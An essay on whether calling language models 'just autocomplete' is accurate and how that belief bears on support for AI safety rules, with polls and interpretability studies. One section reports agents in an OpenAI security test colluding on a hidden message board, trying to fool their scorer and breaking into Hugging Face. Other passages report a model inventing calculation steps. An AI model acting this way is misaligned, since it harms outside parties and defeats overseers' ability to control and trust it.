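# The belief that AI is "just autocomplete" and its effect on support for safety regulation

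## What "stochastic parrot" and "fancy autocomplete" mean and where they came from

Many people describe large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as "just autocomplete" or "fancy autocomplete". They mean that LLMs do what a phone keyboard does when it suggests the next word, only with far more text and computing power. The linguist Emily Bender coined the scholarly counterpart, "stochastic parrot", for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. These phrases combine several claims, and only some of them concern danger. Still, people in policy debates often make the plausible assumption that anyone who accepts such a description will see little reason for safety rules, since keyboard suggestions are harmless.

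### How a language model writes

Developers build an LLM by training it on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. When the finished model writes, it takes in the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, so that likely tokens turn up more often than unlikely ones. It adds that token to the end of the text, and the process repeats. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes this as sampling a path through a branching tree of possible next tokens. The word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" comes from probability theory, where it describes processes that involve chance.

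Language models resemble the predictive text on a phone keyboard. Gary Marcus, an author and entrepreneur who has long criticised LLMs, gave the standard example in a CNN Business interview, carried by KTVZ in *No, Google's AI is not sentient*: someone types that they are really hungry and starts to say where they want to go, and the phone suggests "restaurant". IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* makes the same comparison for GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced in 2019, and traces it back to work by the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov. In the early twentieth century, Markov used a string of 20,000 letters to estimate whether the next letter of a text would be a vowel or a consonant. GPT-2 did something comparable with words, after learning from 8 million articles. OpenAI itself described GPT-2 in similarly plain terms, without contempt,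 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which says the model was "trained simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text.

As language models grew, they could use more of the preceding text. Bender and colleagues explain that older predictors looked back over five words or fewer. Models with the transformer design, which today's chatbots use, take in much longer stretches, and their output seems coherent over whole paragraphs. Models grew from about 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Google's BERT in 2019 to about 1.6 trillion in Google's Switch-C in 2021.

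The journalist Kelsey Piper shows how much further training matters in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in early 2026. She ran a copy of GPT-2 that had been through only the prediction stage. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued her sentence with an invented clause about a president who resigned under fire instead of answering. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it produced a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents, because it treated the request as more text to continue. The companies behind current chatbots add a stage that teaches the model to treat such words as an instruction, then use reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, to favour answers that are accurate or that users like. The model still produces text one token at a time, and people who agree on all of this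 still disagree about whether "autocomplete" is a fair name for the result.

### The parrot paper and what it warned about

Bender's phrase was based on a theory of meaning. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller, also a computational linguist, published what Elizabeth Weil, in her New York magazine profile of Bender, calls the octopus paper. It imagines an octopus that taps the cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to reply, without having seen the things they write about. A year later, Bender and colleagues restated the argument that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a language model's training data contain only the forms.

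"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" therefore defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". It argues that readers supply the meaning they find in the output, because people in conversation constantly guess at each other's beliefs and intentions, and they keep guessing when there is nobody on the other side. It also cites experiments in which researchers removed misleading cues from some standard language tests, which showed how far the models had relied on those cues. The models dated from 2018 to 2020, before ChatGPT.

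The phrase "stochastic parrot" is much better known than the argument around it, which was a warning about the harms of large language models. Internet text overrepresents some people and some opinions, so a model that learns from it will repeat and even amplify their prejudices. Extremists could use a fluent model to fill recruitment forums with fake sympathisers, a possibility that two other researchers had already explored with GPT-3. Bender and colleagues also describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into a call to attack. Models can leak personal information from their training data, and larger ones leak more readily. The paper also warned about emissions from training, citing an earlier study that estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one especially energy-intensive procedure, against about 5 tonnes a year for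 the average person.

None of these harms requires a machine that understands or wants anything, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the parrot comparison as a warning. Several of the harms get worse as the imitation improves, because people trust fluent text even though no person or organisation is accountable for it.

The paper's recommendations were for researchers more than for legislators. It urged research groups to weigh environmental and financial costs first, choose and document training data instead of taking whatever was on the web, think early about the people a system might hurt, and pursue research other than building ever larger models. The paper became famous partly because of a labour dispute. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru and her co-authors submitted it in October 2020, and Google fired Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team,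 after she refused to take her name off it. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Mitchell, her colleague at Google, signed the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", as she confirmed to Garson O'Toole, who reported it in *Phrase* (2022), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

### From "glorified" to "spicy"

The autocomplete insult is a little older than ChatGPT. In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, declared that the company's conversational model, LaMDA, was sentient. Marcus answered in *Nonsense on Stilts* that such software "just tries to be the best version of autocomplete it can be". He also told CNN Business that the best way to think of it was as a "glorified version" of phone autocomplete, a remark that Mind Matters (2022) repeated within days. Marcus was disputing the claim that LaMDA was sentient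 and did not discuss regulation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and four days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Language Hat's *Linguist vs chatbots* reproduces the tweet along with Bender's retort that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. Her phrase was less than two years old, but Altman could already expect his followers to recognize it.

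In 2023, computer scientists at Columbia University used the comparison to teach people about ChatGPT. *What Should We Expect From ChatGPT?* explains that the underlying model picks the most likely next word, "kind of like autocomplete", and adds in the same paragraph that ChatGPT's developers trained it to follow instructions. Others used the comparison to deflate the hype around AI. The blog The Cleverest published *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), and on 9 March the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2023), in *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*, predicted that people would one day feel silly about their "autocomplete worship".

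Unlike "stochastic parrot", the autocomplete phrases have no acknowledged inventor, and much of their use has been in comment threads. A reader of the technology site OSnews called ChatGPT and similar systems "a glorified autocomplete". A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge preferred "autocomplete on steroids" to "stochastic parrot" because, he said, LLMs do not use explicit probabilities. Another reader corrected him, pointing out that a model uses probabilities to choose its next token. People can evidently be sure of the description without clearly understanding how the models work.

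The language has also spread to books and newspapers. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on what the parrot phrase means, quotes "souped-up autocomplete" from a 2025 book by Bender and Alex Hanna. By early 2026, Piper was complaining that newspapers "love printing this claim". Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* defends the parrot comparison, starting from the point that parrots mimic human speech brilliantly but do not understand words as people do.

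### An older quarrel

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the person's own words into a question, yet people confided in it. Junkee's *No, Google's Chatbot Isn't Sentient, We're Just Idiots* discusses the LaMDA affair alongside this history and quotes Bender's complaint that people have not "learned how to stop imagining a mind" behind machine-made words. Weizenbaum had also noticed the opposite tendency, remarking in his 1966 paper on ELIZA that a program's magic crumbles away once someone explains its workings in plain language. "It only predicts the next word" is a short, easily understood explanation that removes the magic in the same way.

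Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for people's habit of no longer saying a task takes intelligence once a machine can do it. In the usual sequence, as Aaronson gives it, people considered chess the highest test of human strategy until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and then called Go the deeper game. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, doubters asked for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aaronson had bet $100 that this would happen by 2026, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People who change the test this way aren't necessarily acting in bad faith. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess takes less general intelligence than people had supposed. It is harder to conclude the same about a task when the program that does it also writes software and answers legal questions.

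### Three claims in one phrase

Aaronson mocks a style of argument that he calls "Justaism". It starts by calling GPT "justa" next-token predictor, then a gigantic autocomplete and a stochastic parrot, and concludes that AI taking over from humanity is a fantasy or a cynical distraction. His list is a caricature, but it shows that "merely autocomplete" combines claims about how a system works, what it can do and whether it has agency.

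The process claim is that an LLM works by predicting text. Nobody seriously disputes this as a description of the first stage of training or of how the model produces words, but people disagree about how much else is going on.

The ability claim is that such a system can only recombine what it has read, and so must fail at anything really new. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what readers tend to infer from the word "just": that the models are doing parlour tricks, rely on rote memory, and cannot form or carry out plans. The process claim does not establish any of this. A program that has to guess the next line of a worked calculation will guess better if it can do the calculation, so training on prediction may produce abilities that the word "prediction" does not suggest. Experiments on the models themselves are needed to find out how far it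 has done so.

Things without goals can be dangerous, as asbestos is. This makes the agency claim weak where it infers that an LLM cannot be dangerous because it has no goals of its own. The blogger who called GPT-3 "spicy autocomplete" wrote in the same short post that text generators pose an existential threat to democracy through targeted misinformation. Bender and colleagues devoted most of their paper to harms from systems that, in their view, had no intentions. A lack of goals would rule out only the narrower danger of a system that works against people on its own account.

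In *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson challenges a sceptic by arguing that if LLMs are parrots and will stay parrots, there is no reason to pause their development, because they will neither make plans to take over the world nor help evil people to make them. A system would need aims to plan a takeover itself, but it would need only skills to help a criminal, so the second danger disappears only if LLMs lack those skills.

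*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* divides the phrase into seven claims, most of which fit under these three headings. The two exceptions are the claims that reasoning requires someone who can be held to account for what they assert, and that a mind needs some ingredient that computation cannot supply. A person can believe either and still expect LLMs to become extremely capable. The essay's larger criticism is that people who agree on the slogan would give different advice and would change their minds on different evidence. Opinion polls call for the same caution, because a respondent who agrees that a chatbot works by predicting the next word has accepted the process claim but may not accept the other two.

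### Two kinds of rules

"Safety regulation" also covers two kinds of rules, frontier safety rules and deployment rules. Frontier safety rules apply to the most capable models, and include required testing, approval before release and limits on the pace of development. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Deployment rules cover how people and companies use AI and who is responsible for harm, through liability, disclosure, and requirements about data and bias. For example, the same Act requires companies that offer chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

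Someone who thinks of LLMs as autocomplete can strongly support deployment rules. If the danger is fluent text with nobody behind it, disclosure and liability are the obvious answers. The case for frontier rules depends more on LLMs having the ability and agency that the autocomplete view denies, because models are tested before release in case they can do something dangerous or might do it unprompted. The question in the 2021 paper's subtitle, whether language models can be too big, doesn't fit neatly with either kind of rule. It was about the largest models of the day, but the reasons for asking it were energy, bias and undocumented data.

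## How accurate the description is

Describing the process as autocomplete is accurate for the first stage of training. The description is also precise enough to quantify, and the figures show why it tells us little about what AI can do.

### The training objective

In this stage the training software feeds the model a stretch of real text. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the software checks how much of that probability went to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is

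loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token and ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 0.9 the loss is 0.105, and with p at 0.1 it is 2.303. The software then nudges the model's parameters in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and moves on to more text.

The losses on individual tokens add up to the loss on the whole passage. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The probability of the phrase is the product, 0.18, and the three losses add up to about 1.71, which is −ln(0.18). So although the model predicts one token at a time, the training objective rewards it for predicting long passages well, and that often means anticipating what comes later. For example, a model needs some idea of the next word to choose well between "a" and "an".

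Word frequencies alone are not enough to predict text well. If a text contains "37 × 24 =", and for simplicity each number is one token, a model that has learned only that a number comes next might spread its probability evenly over 1,000 numbers. It then gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and has a loss of 6.91. A model that computes 888 and gives it nearly all the probability has a loss near zero. A model could also reach that loss by memorizing the answer, since there are only 8,100 products of two-digit numbers. But there are 81 million products of four-digit numbers, and at that size a method for multiplying takes much less space to store than a table. The loss falls whenever the right token becomes more probable, so nobody can tell from the training objective whether a model has learned to multiply or has memorized the answers.

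Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, used to add 36 and 59. One computation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as schools teach. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Both sides of the autocomplete argument can find some support here, because the model did calculate the answer but imitated human explanations when describing how.

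### What later training adds

Part of the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and they adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher with the second model. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the reward can instead come from checking the result. For example, the LLM writes a program, software tests it, and if it passes, training strengthens whatever produced it. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that developers repeat this kind of strengthening and weakening billions of times until the model performs well, and that how the model does so internally is the mystery.

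After this training, the model still computes a probability for each possible next token, but the probabilities no longer estimate how a web document would continue. They are closer to tendencies to act in one way or another. A phone keyboard also adapts to its owner, but it isn't trained to write working programs, as the model is.

"Trained to predict text" is an incomplete description because it fits only one stage of training. Even for that stage, it identifies the signal that shaped the model but doesn't explain how the model works. Similarly, evolution selects only for reproductive success, but nobody could work out from that fact how an eye focuses.

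### Redescription and the argument from form

Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a mistake it calls the "redescription fallacy". A critic commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some mental capacity simply because what it does can be described in lower-level, less flattering terms, such as multiplying matrices or predicting tokens. Concluding that AI lacks a capacity simply because it is "just autocomplete" would be an example. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings. That description is true, but it gives no reason to think that hammers and strings can't make harmony. Millière and Buckner think the fallacy belongs to a wider habit of treating questions about neural networks as purely theoretical, and they want experiments on the behaviour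 and inner workings of trained models to settle as many of them as possible.

Bender's argument about form and meaning is the best reply because it tries to supply the missing reason. In the octopus paper, she and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey, usually about something outside language, and they argue that no amount of text can teach that link. The octopus in their thought experiment manages small talk until an islander writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has some sticks, and that she needs to know how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller also argue that a system that had read a great deal of program code, but had never seen a program run, could not learn what the programs do.

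This is a serious argument, but it has become harder to apply to today's models. Text about the world reflects much of the world's structure, which is why a model can learn to multiply without counting physical objects. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems trained on form alone, and allowed that a system might learn some meaning from data that tied words to something else. A model trained partly by running its own code and getting feedback on whether it works is no longer in the octopus's position, at least for code.

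A defender of the argument can answer that a pass or fail result gives a model very little contact with the world, and that a chatbot still has no intention to convey anything. If meaning requires such an intention, the defender may well be right, and no test of a model's skills would show otherwise. But then the argument can no longer be used to predict which tasks models will fail. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be useless in an emergency such as a bear attack, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

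### Looking for plans inside the models

In the best-known experiment on what happens inside an LLM, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. They found that internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" was already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

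The researchers ran a similar test by asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model showed internal activity representing Texas before it answered "Austin", and when they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A model that had memorised the question and its answer would not have behaved like that.

Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the rhyme result as contradicting the view that AI models are sophisticated autocomplete. The result does count against the idea that a model considers only the next word. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What's the plan?* that it rests on a few persuasive examples from one model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They tried simpler methods on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds,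 they averaged the model's internal activity over lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for the other, and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. This usually changed the rhyme, and it also changed the words leading up to it. One model that would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

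In their other check, they took the second lines that the models had written, removed the first lines and the final words, and had the models fill in the gap without any interference. Every model restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the middle of each line must already have been leading towards it.

Other researchers have found less planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted something as a plan only if part of the model's internal activity represented a later word, and if suppressing that activity both removed the word and changed the words before it. Nothing in the couplet met both conditions. On short programming exercises, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised.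 In one exercise, activity linked to a "2" that would appear later in a formula steered the model towards that formula. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model tried another approach and its code failed the tests.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, copied a model's internal state at the line break from one couplet into another to test whether the second couplet's rhyme would change to match the first's. In Gemma-3-27B it did so 63% of the time, though they used only five pairs of prompts and the plausible range is 48% to 78%. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, copying the state had almost no effect. A simple classifier could still identify the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in those models, but the models evidently did not use that information and instead relied on the last word of the first line as they wrote.

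The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Maar and colleagues count a steerable rhyme at the last word as part of a plan, while Ma and Rui asked whether the plan had moved to the line break. Whether a model that keeps referring back to "grab it" is planning or only reacting is partly a matter of definition. Planning is probably real in some models and patchy in many. A rhyme is also a very short plan, with about eight tokens between the line break and the final word, so it does not show that a model can carry out a scheme lasting days.

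The methods have limits too. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and in 2025 a researcher needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how internal features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Sceptics can also point to an Anthropic experiment that Jeffrey describes in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. A model used different internal mechanisms for "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red", rather than checking both against a single picture of the world, as one might have expected.

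In July 2026 Anthropic described a new method that finds, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. The company used it to identify what Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) calls a small internal workspace, where Claude holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only picks the next word. Axios also notes that Anthropic has not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything.

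### A disproof, and a lot of guessing

Mathematics is a good test of the claim that LLMs can only recombine what they have read, because experts can check the answers.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does better, but the number still grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than that. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by finding a family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.5 when n is a trillion, but it grows without limit, and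 the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

OpenAI had been trying the model, a general-purpose one not trained specifically for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which the Fields medallist Tim Gowers calls the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the original paper has no human co-authors, though one person ran the model and two others verified its work.

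The proof used tools from algebraic number theory that specialists there already knew well, though they were surprised that these tools applied to distances between points on a plane. Human mathematicians also build proofs from known tools, so calling the proof recombination doesn't rescue the claim about ability. If "recombining" includes solving a problem that resisted mathematicians for nearly 80 years, the word no longer describes a limit worth mentioning. The result still leaves room for a narrower scepticism, because it doesn't show that prediction alone produces this skill. OpenAI's model was a reasoning model that had been through much more than the prediction stage.

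The same generation of models makes mistakes that fit the autocomplete description rather well. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge, whose current version dates from October 2026. The rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the best accuracy, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 22% wrong, out of the 32% it missed, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right, about 59% by the same arithmetic, but gave wrong answers far less often.

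Training on prediction encourages guessing, because the model must always assign probabilities to possible next words and gets no credit for abstaining. Later training can counteract this, and the spread from 4% to about 69% suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some idea of the mechanism. By default, the model said that it lacked enough information, but recognising a well-known name switched this default off. When the researchers artificially triggered that recognition for an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the model said quite consistently that he played chess. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model also sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, though the researchers could find no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to invent the steps.

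Scores can also depend heavily on the software around the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with special software and 62.7% on the benchmark's standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles meant to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Even the lower score is far beyond what a keyboard's autocomplete can do.

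### The Hugging Face break-in

The agency claim, in its simplest form, is that an LLM has no aims and only continues a text. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. The models were working as agents, meaning that software let them take a series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

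OpenAI hosted three outside investigators for six days, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve, and most of the effort on the board went into ways of cheating. As far as the investigators could tell from the agents' written reasoning, their main reason for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents ruined their own chances on an exercise to get information for the others. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly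 from a general inclination to help their "peers".

The agents gained nothing by it. Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

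People set the original aim of passing the exercises, but the agents added the cooperation and the attack. OpenAI's account of the causes doesn't require the agents to have had desires in any rich sense. Cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had rewarded some of it. One could go further and say that an agent reading hundreds of messages about an attack was simply continuing the pattern, as a text predictor would. Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since their usual target was the scorer. The investigators had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse much of the material, and a model's written reasoning is not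 always a faithful record of what it did. So the incident is weak evidence that LLMs have wishes of their own, but strong evidence that they can spend several days on a course of action nobody asked for.

Only the second of those matters much for danger, since harm requires neither understanding nor goals. A wrong drug dose, stated confidently, can injure a patient if someone acts on it, whether it came from a careless doctor or a guessing chatbot. With agents, no one has to act on the text, because the software carries out the actions itself. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

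## What the public thinks a chatbot does

The autocomplete description can only change people's views of safety rules if they believe it, and most Americans don't seem to. When pollsters asked Americans what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question, the most common answer was that it looks the answer up.

### The database picture

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how ChatGPT works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses their data. Given four possible answers, 45% of respondents said that ChatGPT looks up the exact answer in a database, and 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The rest thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses (21%) or that a person in the background writes each answer (6%). Regular chatbot users answered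 similarly, with 27% choosing prediction and 44% choosing the database.

People mostly know what a chatbot is for. In the same survey, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, and only a few thought that they mainly play video games or control robots. Respondents did worse on a question about how AI systems learn to write. The best answer, chosen by 39%, was that they read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. That last answer is partly right, since developers have people write and compare answers in the later stages of training. Frequent users and college graduates did better on this question, and older people tended to choose the programmers' rules.

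Since 39% got the learning question right and only 28% chose prediction, at least 11% of the sample knew that AI learns from text but did not think it answers by predicting words. They may believe that training stores text for the chatbot to look up.

It is understandable that people think a chatbot looks up its answers. They had used search engines for two decades before ChatGPT, and little of what they read about chatbots would have corrected them. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about LLMs in health, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The items were generally positive, and the risk they mentioned was mostly that the information might be bad. They rarely explained that an LLM generates its text instead of retrieving it. Kelsey Piper, by contrast, complained in 2026 that newspapers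 love printing the claim that AI only predicts the next word. Both could be right, because she was writing later and about AI in general, and the claim may hardly reach people who don't follow AI news closely.

Some respondents may also have had a good reason to choose the database, since ChatGPT can search the web and they may have seen it look something up. A quiz in *PatchLens* (2026), a project that explains to non-experts how language models work internally, words the choice more carefully. The wrong answer is that the model consulted an internal database of facts and returned the stored value, and the right answer is that it generated the reply from patterns in its training and the reply happened to match a true fact.

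### How many people really hold the belief

The 28% figure probably overstates how many people know how an LLM works. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that they were unsure. Anyone who ruled out the hidden typist and picked at random among the other three answers would have chosen prediction a third of the time, more often than respondents did. If 10% of the sample knew the answer and a fifth of the rest guessed it, the total would also be 28%, but the survey can't show how close that split is to the truth.

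Many people choose "not sure" when a poll offers it. In April 2026 YouGov asked Americans what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% knew, and 48% said they weren't sure. Even among people who use AI daily, only 41% knew. People who don't recognise the term have probably not followed the argument about stochastic parrots, though they may still understand the technology.

Pollsters do not appear to have repeated Searchlight's question since. The closest survey is Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which found that 59% of Americans said in August 2026 that they understand the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. It also asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and found a gap between how much people know and how much they think they know. Rising confidence is therefore poor evidence that fewer people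 think of a chatbot as a database.

Searchlight's question about "hallucination" mostly tests vocabulary, rather than whether people know that AI can be wrong. Only 51% knew that the word refers to AI making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Non-users did slightly better than users, by 52% to 49%. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025 that asked about both. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive. Two thirds rejected the idea that an AI with an internet connection never makes things up, and 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded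 real.

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database will trust it too much, because they take the answers for verified facts. That is plausible, but the Wisconsin results suggest that people can believe this and still distrust chatbots a fair amount. Someone who has caught ChatGPT in a mistake can attribute it to a bad entry in the database.

### "Predicts" and "merely predicts"

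Anyone who firmly believed that AI is just autocomplete would almost certainly have picked the prediction answer, so at most about 28% of respondents held that belief in August 2025. The true figure must be lower, because the answer was correct and people who knew how LLMs work would also have picked it, including researchers who are frightened of them. The question covers only the process claim described earlier, not the claims about ability and agency.

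Other polls come closer to those two. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trust AI to do various things. For creating original ideas, 38% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 52% said not much or not at all. This is an imperfect measure of the ability claim, since a novelist who thinks AI steals from other writers might answer "not at all" without doubting its skill. Still, the 52% is nearly twice the share who chose prediction in Searchlight's survey. Many of the people who doubt that AI can be original presumably reached that view without thinking about next-word prediction.

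Eom and colleagues asked people whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed at least somewhat, 33% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Fewer than a quarter thought that such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision. Yet 65% agreed that generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions", which is an odd view to hold of a machine that only follows instructions. Some of them may have meant that the companies should be held responsible, and the phrase "its decisions" could also lead people to think of the system as making decisions. Either way, many people don't apply a consistent theory of AI from one question to the next.

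Before answering, respondents to the Wisconsin survey also read that generative AI makes new content "by learning patterns and structures from existing data" and can produce "unique and original creations". This may have led them to credit the technology with more independence than they otherwise would have.

The 45% who imagine a database and the 21% who imagine a script hold pictures that can make AI seem at least as harmless as autocomplete. A database does nothing until someone queries it, and a script contains only what somebody put in it. If AI followed a script, OpenAI's agents could have attacked another company's computers in July 2026 only if a person had written the attack into them. Learning that chatbots predict words might therefore make these people more worried rather than less, because a system that generates its answers can produce things its makers never wrote.

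The belief that a chatbot follows a script has a different implication for liability. If a programmer or a hidden typist wrote an answer that hurts a person, someone is plainly to blame, and the case for holding the company responsible is easier to see than if the text came from billions of adjusted parameters. We can't tell from the Searchlight question alone whether people reason this way.

### What people compare AI to

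*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" in their own words, so that they weren't limited to the preset categories of a multiple-choice question. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, an online panel, between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, and told them that accuracy didn't matter. Removing answers that appeared to be written by ChatGPT left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until they had 20.

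People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%), a computer (7%) or a library (5%). None of the 20 groups of comparisons is about predicting text. The closest are the mirror (4%), which includes people who called AI an echo chamber, and the synthesizer (3%), which combines existing elements into something new. One respondent did write "Its a computer predicting the next word" and added that it has no understanding.

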